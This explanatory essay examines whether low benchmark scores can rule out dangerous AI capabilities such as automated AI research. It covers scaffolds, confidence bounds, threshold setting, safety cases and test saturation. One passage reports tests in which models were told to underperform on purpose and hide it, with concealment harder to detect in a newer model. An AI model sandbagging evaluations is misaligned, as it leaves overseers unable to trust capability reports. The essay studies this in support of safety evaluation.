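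To see whether a test has used enough computing, McFadyen and colleagues look at how fast the score is still rising at the end:

slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

The slope estimates how many points a budget ten times as large would add if the trend continued. For example, a model that scores 40% with half the budget and 43% with all of it has a slope of about 10 points. The researchers regard a slope below 1 point as weak growth. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested still had slopes above 1 point at 50 million tokens, so their scores were only lower bounds. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but scores might rise again with a different scaffold.

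Jason Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured the effect of the scaffold separately by running five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7's scores with its best and worst scaffolds were 28 points apart, or 14 points if runs spoiled by a software defect are included. The simplest scaffold also had slightly different tools, which may account for some of the difference.

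Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results contradicted this. Among the Anthropic models, Opus, the most capable, gained the most from the more elaborate scaffolds at the harder level. He also cites a 2025 measurement by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation effort and 62.2% with a lot.

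### Safety margins and fixed budgets

One answer to this problem is to set the threshold low enough to allow for better elicitation later. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* is a template policy for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced. It sets its threshold scores "conservatively to err on the side of safety" because simple benchmarks only approximate dangerous abilities.

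Suppose a developer believes that a model able to automate research would score at least 70% on a test with the best possible set-up. If the developer's own set-up might miss 28 points, as the worst scaffold did for Opus 4.7, it should lower its threshold to 42%. A margin that large removes most of the test's headroom. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models Scale AI tested when it released SWE-bench Pro, scored 42.7% with Scale's more generous set-up. A developer with a 42% threshold could not have used the test to rule that model out, even when the benchmark was new. The margin may also be too small, because it is based on gaps already observed and a new scaffold could produce a larger one.

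A developer can instead make a narrower claim by fixing the scaffold, token limit, number of submissions and any feedback in advance, then reporting the model's score under those conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a claim about ability without such details is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". The details at least let readers judge whether someone else might put more effort into raising the score.

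How much effort testers should make depends on who would use the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, quotes one that requires testers to allow for the resources "available to actors in threat models". The actor might be a lone amateur in the case of bioweapons, but for automated AI research it is the developer itself, which has more computing power than almost anyone and builds its own scaffolds. A test that allows only a few dollars per task can't show what agents do for the median OpenAI researcher, who uses $2,400 worth of agents a day at customer prices.

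The budget should therefore grow with the company's own use, but new scores then can't be compared with old ones. McFadyen and colleagues recommend running successive models with the same protocol over the same wide range of budgets. This requires retesting older models whenever the range expands, which is expensive but shows how much of an apparent improvement came from the larger budget.

A model can score low because it refuses to answer, so a conservative scoring method counts refusals as correct. On a biology test with 60 multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. Models probably refuse much less often when asked to debug a training run, so this correction would matter less for tests of AI research.

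A model could also score low on purpose. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to hide that they were doing this, and reports that it was harder to detect in Astra than in Sol.

### How much luck could explain

Even with perfect elicitation, a test contains only a sample of the tasks that matter. A developer therefore needs the upper confidence bound, which is how high the model's true success rate could be, given the result.

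It is easiest to calculate when a model fails everything. If the model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails all of n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 100 tasks, the bound is 3%. The shortcut is less accurate for small tests. With ten tasks, it gives 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%.

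The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on seven hacking challenges from its hardest category, and Astra solved none of them. With seven failures, the exact upper bound on its success rate is 35%, so Astra might still solve a third of such challenges. Irregular would need to test Astra on about 60 challenges, and Astra would have to fail them all, to lower the bound to 5%.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide less evidence than attempts at new tasks. If a model tried each of seven challenges six times and failed every time, the formula would give a bound of 7% for 42 attempts. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the testers would have little more than seven independent results. In his GAIA study, Jason Starace accounted for this by resampling whole questions, with all the attempts at each, to estimate his margins of error.

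Most low scores are not zero, and then the calculation is longer. A common method is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For GPT-6 Astra's 32 fixes out of 41 on OpenAI's debugging evaluation, the formula gives an interval of about 63% to 88%.

A rule-out depends only on the upper end of the confidence interval. If the developer accepts a 5% risk of error on that side alone, z becomes 1.645 and the upper bound is about 87%. With an indicative threshold of 85%, Astra's score would be 7 points too low to trigger an alarm, but the test could not exclude a true success rate above the threshold. The test could exclude that with 95% confidence only if Astra had fixed no more than about 30 bugs, or 73%. OpenAI's safety report on Astra shows Wilson intervals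 on several charts, but the text gives no interval for this score.

Sampling error matters here because OpenAI uses the score to judge how well Astra would debug its researchers' future experiments, and those will contain other bugs. It would not matter if the only question were whether Astra reached the threshold on these 41 bugs.

Ten times as many bugs with the same success rate would narrow the interval to between 74% and 82%, but it would be hard to collect 410 bugs that each took an experienced researcher hours or days to fix, and to preserve the code and equipment needed to reproduce them. Other evidence can compensate for a small sample. METR's time-horizon interval for GPT-5.6 Sol was too wide to be useful, so METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. That reasoning supports a rule-out only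 if the existing models are well below the threshold.

### Hard for the wrong reasons

A rule-out test needs tasks that a dangerous model would almost certainly pass. The ideal task is an easy but essential part of the dangerous job, since a model that fails it can't do the whole job. OpenAI applies this logic to a biology test where models predict how small changes affect a human protein called SHP2. It treats a low score as possible evidence of limited ability, partly because the task is more constrained than designing something new.

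A low score on a harder test can be weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, even if the test has plenty of headroom. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a developer put the chance that its model could automate research at 25%, and a low score cut this to about 8%. Suppose the developer instead uses a much harder test that also demands obscure knowledge, on which 95% of models without the ability score low, but so do 60% of models with it. A low score would then cut the estimate from 25% to only about 17%.

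A low score on Humanity's Last Exam would not establish that a model can't automate AI research. An excellent research engineer would get most of its questions about other fields wrong, and a model could too without being any worse at training language models.

OpenAI's retired protein-binding test shows that even a score of zero can establish little. Each model received five candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind to a target, but wasn't told how many would. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, and the newer and generally more capable GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0%. If naming the right candidate was enough to succeed, a model choosing one at random would have scored 20%. Astra's zero may therefore reflect its approach to the question more than its knowledge of proteins.

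A model might also do research differently from people. A human team has limited time, so it depends on good judgment about which experiments to run. An AI system with enough computing power might instead run hundreds of poorly chosen experiments and keep the few that work. A low score on a test of that judgment would not show that the system can't do research this cruder way. Tasks from a developer's own research reduce the risk of testing something irrelevant, but they still come from a process people designed around their own strengths and weaknesses.

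### Where threshold scores come from

OpenAI's biology tests show two ways a developer can choose an indicative threshold. For tests of its High level, OpenAI mostly measures experts' performance and sets the threshold at about the 80th percentile of their scores. For the newer tests of its Critical level, it relies largely on expert opinion.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Basis | GPT-6 Astra |
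|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems (High) | 31% | 78th percentile of 36 virologists, rounded up | 55.78% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols (High) | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.36% |
| Changes to the SHP2 protein (Critical) | 0.60 | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts | 0.40 |
| Debugging AI research (High) | Not stated in the text | Not stated in the text | 78.05% |

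OpenAI calls it "difficult" to set a threshold for the SHP2 test and two other new tests. Surveying 14 experts is a reasonable way to start, but they could all be wrong about a score that no model has reached yet.

Thresholds set by measuring experts have a firmer basis, but matching an expert on a test does not show that a model would have the effect the policy is meant to guard against. For AI research, that effect is a speed-up. To check a threshold properly, a developer would measure how much several models speed up its research, then find the test score that corresponds to the speed-up described in its policy.

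OpenAI's framework provides for checks of this general kind, called deep dives, which can include laboratory studies, outside evaluations and consultations with experts. OpenAI says that laboratory studies of how much models help people may change its conclusion about Astra in biology. The self-improvement sections of its reports on Astra and GPT-5.6 describe no comparison between test scores and measured research speed.

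Such measurements are slow, and nobody can observe how a model at the capability threshold scores until one exists, so the first cutoff score always involves some extrapolation. OpenAI judges that GPT-6.2 Astra has reached High, so it can now use that model's scores to check whether it set the cutoff in the right place. The check would be circular if OpenAI had based that judgment mainly on the same scores.

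Some evidence suggests that a model can affect research before it reaches an official threshold. OpenAI had not rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High when Sol handled the post-training of the smaller Luna model. According to The Decoder, the researcher Kathy Shi said during the presentation that a team of senior researchers might previously have done such work. One successful job is far from giving every researcher a very good assistant, but a developer could compare this kind of result with Sol's test scores to see whether the threshold is too high.

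### What an inability argument has to cover

Safety researchers have tried to write down everything a rule-out requires, using safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and air traffic systems already write them. An inability argument is a safety case built on the claim that an AI system could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

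*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni et al., 2024) observed that developers were relying mainly on inability arguments. OpenAI has since had to abandon this argument for cybersecurity because it judges that Astra has reached the Critical level, and it depends on safeguards instead.

Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out a standard inability argument with these conditions:

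1. A red team, meaning people who think like attackers, has identified ways in which users or the AI system could cause serious harm.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks that a system would have to be able to do in order to carry out any of those plans.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them, for instance with examples of people doing them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the system's ability to do such tasks.
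5. The system will remain unable to do them while it is in use, even if it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding dangerous plans as the users and the AI system are.

A coding benchmark supplies tasks for the second condition, but someone still has to argue that automated research would be impossible without the ability to do them. The condition on fine-tuning is also demanding. OpenAI says it used scaffolding and prompting, among other methods, on Astra, and that additional fine-tuning could bring out more ability. A developer would need a separate set of similar bugs for training, because a model fine-tuned on the same 41 debugging problems used to test it might memorize the fixes.

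Later work divides the argument into smaller claims. Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a version that names several red lines and, for each, asks for separate evidence that the system has not crossed it. They don't claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-future systems. Goemans and colleagues (2024) published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks.

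### When a rule-out expires

The fifth of Clymer and colleagues' conditions concerns time, which a test score leaves out. People can use the same low score to support claims of very different scope:

| Claim | What could end it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| This model scored below the threshold with this set-up | Only an error in the test | OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro |
| This model lacks the ability | A better scaffold, more computing or fine-tuning | Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 43.6% to 59.6% on MLE-bench in under three months |
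| This developer's models lack the ability | The next model | GPT-6.2 Astra reached High 75 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, which had not |

The measurement directly supports only the narrowest claim. To make the second, a developer must also assume something about future scaffolds and fine-tuning. The risk of that assumption depends on whether the developer can reverse its decision about releasing the model. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can test it again when a better scaffold appears and restrict its use if the score is too high. A company that has published a model's weights can't take them back, so its claim has to remain true after every improvement anyone makes later.

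OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment when a change in how people can use a model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, makes the old report unreliable. But if OpenAI has cleared a model, the versions it makes by fine-tuning or distillation (training another model to imitate the original) ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in ability. This avoids a lot of testing on minor updates, but a developer may have no reason for suspicion until it runs the test, particularly if an update meant to improve customer service also made the model better at debugging.

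A claim about future models needs a forecast. METR's template has developers estimate how much computing power it would take to train a model that exceeds the threshold scores. Below that amount, they could expect the rule-out to hold for models they had not yet built. But a better scaffold can raise scores with no extra training, and progress on a benchmark can be uneven. SWE-bench Pro scores were nearly flat in early 2026, and a developer extrapolating from them would have expected a rise of one or two points, but Claude Mythos Preview raised the record by about 20.

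## Can test makers stay ahead of the models?

Test makers can still build tests that the best models fail, but at the current rate of progress each new test may support a rule-out for only a few months. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. A good test takes months to build, and longer tasks also make it slower to measure how well skilled people do. Tests based on unsolved problems and original research leave models more room to improve, but success on them is better evidence that a model has an ability than failure is that it lacks one.

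### The price of longer tasks

A METR researcher made the pessimistic case in a personal essay in early 2026. If METR wanted 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours, timing two people on each would require 3,200 hours of specialists' work. The researcher expects this would easily cost more than $1 million, and designing the tasks would cost extra. In 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, had cost about $100,000.

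The estimate is equivalent to more than $300 an hour, twice the rate METR used in its NanoGPT trial. At $150 an hour, the work would cost $480,000, so the estimate may include recruitment and failed attempts. At either rate, the cost rises quickly as tasks get longer. If time horizons double every four months, a test maker will need tasks eight times as long a year later to stay equally far ahead. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would take 25,600 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work.

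Two people who build benchmarks at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, are more optimistic. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Tom Adamczewski argues that the benefits of a good test may grow as fast as its cost, because knowing what AI systems can't do matters more as they become more powerful. His colleague Greg Burnham suggests judging the cost of benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue. They have a professional interest in the answer, but they are probably right about the cost. Even $10 million would be a small expense for a company deciding whether to release a leading model.

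Extra money does less to shorten the time needed to build a test. The METR researcher warns that models may saturate a test before its makers finish it, and thinks that if progress continues at its current rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading systems. METR published its first time-horizon suite in March 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 the following January, but a month later METR considered it nearly saturated. METR also warns that its limited capacity may lead it to measure some models late or not at all.

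### How long would a new test last?

A simple formula shows how the pace of progress, the difficulty of the tasks and the time needed to build them affect a test's usefulness. It is only an illustration:

usable life = doubling time × log₂(hardest task length / current time horizon) − building time

The logarithm gives the number of times the time horizon must double to reach the length of the hardest tasks. If those tasks are eight times as long as the horizon when work on the test begins, the horizon must double three times, which takes a year at four months per doubling. If the test takes nine months to build, it will be useful for the remaining three months.

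The table changes one input at a time. The 3.6-month doubling time is the one reported for recent models on METR's longer tasks.

| Case | Doubling time | Hardest task / horizon | Building time | Usable life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 months | 8 | 9 months | 3 months |
| Slightly faster progress | 3.6 months | 8 | 9 months | 1.8 months |
| Much slower progress | 7 months | 8 | 9 months | 12 months |
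| Tasks twice as long | 4 months | 16 | 9 months | 7 months |
| Tasks half as long | 4 months | 4 | 9 months | −1 month |
| Building twice as fast | 4 months | 8 | 4.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Building takes a year | 4 months | 8 | 12 months | None |

A negative result means models can do the hardest tasks before the test comes out. Making the tasks twice as long doubles the work of timing people but adds only four months of usable life. Building the test in half the time adds slightly more than four months.

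These figures are optimistic for a rule-out, which usually requires tasks well beyond the model's horizon. If the tasks must be at least twice as long as the horizon, the test loses one more doubling time, and the starting case falls from three months to minus one.

Progress is also less smooth than the formula assumes. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes a test of reasoning over long texts on which no model reached 40% before Claude Mythos scored 80%. A developer relying on that test would have had almost no warning of the jump.

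Eventually, people can't finish the tasks in time. GPT-6 Astra can reportedly do tasks that take a person a working week, or about 40 hours. Tasks eight times as long would take eight weeks, which fits into a nine-month building period. But after another year of progress at the same rate, models could do 320-hour tasks, and tasks eight times as long would take one person 64 weeks. Models would catch up in 52 weeks, before the first person had finished. Hiring more people would let a test maker time more tasks at once, but it wouldn't shorten any one attempt. The test maker could estimate the times instead, but the rule-out would then depend on a guess.

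### Fresh questions and private ones

Test makers can keep an old test useful by regularly replacing its questions. LiveCodeBench, a coding test from 2024, records when each problem came out and tests a model only on problems newer than the model's training data. This prevents memorization, but someone has to keep finding problems and running models. The newsletter article *High INT, Low WIS* notes that nobody had updated the LiveCodeBench leaderboard since the latest submission, nine months earlier.

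Even a well-maintained test of this kind doesn't put a lasting upper bound on ability, because new problems of the same difficulty don't add headroom. They help a developer rule out high ability in a weak model that has memorized the old answers, but not in a model that can also solve the new problems.

Private tasks have the same limitation, and private benchmarks have saturated about as much as public ones. Private tasks can take little work to create if a company already has the material. OpenAI's researchers had to fix the 41 bugs used in its debugging evaluation anyway, so the main extra work was probably turning them into a test. However, a company has a limited number of bugs suitable for this.

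Experts can also write tasks specifically for testing models, as OpenAI has recommended. GPQA is an example, although it is public. Experts wrote its questions, reviewed each other's work and checked that specialists in other fields found the questions hard. Burnham thinks GPQA took about two years to saturate, from late 2023 to the winter of 2025, while the METR researcher says it took barely more than one. They may be using different standards for saturation. Careful writing makes a low score more trustworthy because fewer tasks are broken, but it can't stop scores from rising.

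### Tests that AI helps to build

The models that saturate tests can also help people make new ones. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, the engineers' most common verdict on every task flagged by the automated filter was something other than "not broken". OpenAI says faults are easier to find now than even a short time ago. It still needed engineers to check the flagged tasks, and it did not publish the cost.

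MirrorCode goes further by using existing software to supply the tasks and the correct answers. The model receives a program's documentation and a copy it can run but can't read, then has to write a new program that behaves identically. Testers can make the test harder by choosing a larger program, from a ten-line utility up to something like the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. METR funded the project and developed it with Epoch AI (Rein, 2026, *MirrorCode*).

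Adamczewski, who did most of the engineering, guessed that AI had doubled his speed, though he warned that people are bad at estimating this. He had meant the test to be very hard, but models could do many of the early tasks before its release. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a 2026 forum post, quotes Epoch AI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task Epoch AI believes would take a human engineer weeks.

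The post also asked why METR hadn't added more long tasks to its suite. A reply said that METR was working on it, but that MirrorCode's tasks had turned out less representative of the existing suite.

MirrorCode could put an upper bound on what models can do in one kind of work, because a model that fails to rebuild a fully specified program probably can't manage a software project of that size on its own. But the largest programs tested before release had about 100,000 lines, and the best models had not finished the hardest of them after as many as a billion tokens. Adamczewski's best guess was that they would succeed with more tokens, so testers would have to pay for runs long enough to check that before ruling out the ability. Research also rarely comes with a complete description of the right answer, as MirrorCode's tasks do.

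Using AI to build tests faster may not lengthen the tests' usable lives if AI speeds up its own development by the same amount. In the starting case, cutting the building time to 4.5 months raises the usable life to 7.5 months, but if the doubling time also falls by half, to two months, the usable life is only 1.5 months.

### Tests with plenty of headroom

Tests on which leading models score badly are still easy to find. *SlopCode Bench*, from the data company Snorkel AI, measures how well coding agents cope as a program's requirements change. It has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. GPT-6 Astra passes 16.33% of them by the strict measure and 69.39% by the looser "core" measure. Snorkel AI has also committed $3 million to grants for open benchmarks and related work. Epoch AI suggests testing models on games, especially card games such as Magic: The Gathering, where they would have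 to improve over many rounds as people do.

Low scores on these tests wouldn't rule out automated research. A research team would probably put up with messy code if its experiments gave the right answers, and it doesn't need an expert Magic player. Test makers have to find tasks that are both beyond today's models and essential to the dangerous job, which is much harder than finding something models do badly.

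Unsolved problems seem to offer the most headroom, and no model can have memorized their answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* uses real mathematical questions that nobody has answered. The mathematician who contributes a problem also writes a program to check proposed solutions. Burnham reviews every problem himself, but says the main bottleneck is coming up with problems that are interesting, unsolved and checkable by computer. He doesn't think AI systems are very good at finding them.

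Open problems are useful for detecting an ability, but of little use for ruling one out. The best human experts have failed to solve them, so a model's failure is very weak evidence of inability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 25% chance that its model can automate AI research. Suppose also that a model that could do so would fail a certain open problem 90% of the time, and one that couldn't would fail it 99% of the time. With these invented figures, a failure lowers the developer's estimate only from 25% to 23%, while a success raises it to 77%.

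Each problem also becomes less useful once someone solves it, because later models may learn the solution in training. Testers can get more from a new set of problems by giving it to several models at the same time. They can then check whether newer models do better, with no risk that any of them learned the solutions in training.

### Studying a saturated test before replacing it

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to "retire-and-replace", their term for abandoning a test once the best scores are almost the same. They studied CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which an agent gets a research paper's code and data and has to reproduce the paper's results without being told how to run the code.

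Once agents were doing well, the researchers reviewed records of the agents' attempts with help from language models. They found that 15 tasks had errors, including wrong answers and unsolvable problems, and 20 had shortcuts. These faults had been hard to see earlier because weaker agents didn't get far enough to run into them. This is a serious problem for rule-outs, because developers rely on a test most when models do badly at it, which is also when they are least likely to know about its faults.

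Fixing the tasks did not make the test hard again. The best agent scored 100% on the corrected version, which has 39 tasks, and several others scored 97.4%. On 19 tasks mostly from fields that the original had not covered, such as physics and engineering, two agents scored 100%. But the saturated tests still revealed large differences between agents:

- Cost: GPT-5.3-Codex was as accurate as GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, at about 60% lower cost.
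- Self-knowledge: in repeated runs, five agents succeeded 93% of the time on average, but put their own chance of success at only 32.1%. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.
- Scaffolds: GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with OpenAI's Codex and 51.3% with CORE-Agent, an open-source scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% with CORE-Agent.
- Method: agents that found and fixed the cause of an error succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those that abandoned the original code and wrote their own.

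The scaffold results are the most relevant to a rule-out, because a developer that chose CORE-Agent because it worked perfectly for Opus 4.6 would have underestimated GPT-5.4's score by almost 44 points.

Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomized trial to see how much agents help people. Five of the researchers reproduced results from 20 papers in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without AI. The sessions without AI took 2.11 times as long. The real difference may be larger, because five of the sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with an agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work after a person started it.

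The participants were also study authors and knew when they had an agent, which may have affected the results. The trial tracked how the work went but did not check whether the reproduced answers were correct. Still, it measures how much AI speeds up a real part of research, which an accuracy score can't do.

Developers can therefore learn how useful, expensive and reliable a model is by studying a saturated test further, but they can't restore the upper bound on its ability. If an agent reproduces 39 papers out of 39, the test shows no limit to what it can do, however carefully researchers study its attempts.

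### Original research as a test

The test closest to automated AI research is to give an agent a research question and see whether it can answer it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. The agent received each paper's main question but not the paper itself, and the paper's authors graded the agent's work as conference reviewers.

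One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can separate and control its personality traits. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own usage, computing power for experiments and full internet access. It used OpenClaw, a general-purpose open-source scaffold.

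The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. People had to fix one fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents dropped those ideas after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. In the personality study, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other study, the agent tried several detection methods without success and concluded that no such method could work, which the reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy.

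More time or money would probably not have helped. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Their AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold to check whether OpenClaw had caused the problems. Sol made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. It found a more realistic dataset but still ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

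Two failures in two independent tasks rule out very little statistically, because the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or 78%. The study also has no human baseline. The original authors had worked for months, and a good researcher with only six days might have been rejected too.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. One member of the core research team also coauthored one of the original papers. Some team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this view could have affected the study's design and interpretation.

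As precautions, the team brought in collaborators with other views and surveyed 12 people before sharing any results. The median prediction was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections were not certain in advance. Nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, which did not happen. The team also released the reviews and many of the records, but withheld the detailed logs for the still-unpublished paper.

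The descriptions of how the agents failed are more convincing than the two scores, because the same weaknesses appeared with different questions, models and scaffolds, and readers can check much of the evidence. The study is therefore moderately good evidence that these agents lacked research judgment in mid-2026. It is weaker evidence about the models available now. Even then, Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research.

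A model might also speed up AI development without that judgment. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argue that bottlenecks would limit the effect. If AI does half of the work 100 times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project goes about twice as fast:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98

But Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling in the rate of AI progress, not a hundredfold increase. A model could fail every shadow evaluation and still bring a developer close to that threshold.

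Shadow evaluations are fairly cheap to run but slow to interpret. The team spent more than 100 hours reading the agents' records. Each test also needs an unpublished paper whose authors are willing to take part, and once the paper is public, later models may have read it. Repeating the study with dozens of papers would give a much better upper bound, if the researchers could find enough authors before the next models came out.

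### Other kinds of evidence

A developer that can't get an upper bound from a benchmark has three main alternatives. It can run an uplift trial, which compares people working with and without AI. It can ask experts for forecasts, or let outside assessors examine its models and internal records.

| Method | Speed | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Usually months | Many hours of skilled work, some of it without AI | Outsiders can run it, but need the developer's staff to measure its research |
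| Expert forecast | Days or weeks | Low | High if the experts are outsiders, but they may lack inside information |
| Outside assessors | Weeks, or continuous if they work on site | Specialist staff and secure access | Depends on what the developer shows them and lets them publish |

An uplift trial comes closest to measuring the acceleration that developers' policies describe, but the model may be out of date by the time the results arrive. The METR researcher cites a biology trial that took months. Surveys are faster but less reliable. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, their median estimates were that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR gave reasons to doubt that the gain was so large.

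Forecasts are useful for deciding when to look more closely, but they are too uncertain to clear a model on their own. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed people who work on AI research, evaluation or policy, but even they were too pessimistic about the agents' engineering. A developer can instead survey its staff, who know more about its models, as Anthropic did with 16 employees, but outsiders have good reason to distrust a company's opinion of its own product.

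Outside assessors could combine inside knowledge with independence. They can examine failed projects, staff productivity and unreleased models without waiting for someone to build a test. This makes them the best of the three options for a decision about a new model, as long as the developer can't choose which evidence they see or block their conclusions. The arrangements so far are new and limited. For example, OpenAI had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol.

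More fundamentally, the METR researcher argues that none of these methods can reassure anyone about a model that is dangerous. Once a model can automate research, it will score high on a correct test, an accurate trial will show a large speed-up, and honest assessors will report both. A test with more headroom would show the danger more clearly, but it couldn't provide the upper bound the developer wanted. The researcher does not claim to know what people should do if AI develops faster than anyone can measure it, but thinks they should stop treating the question as hypothetical.
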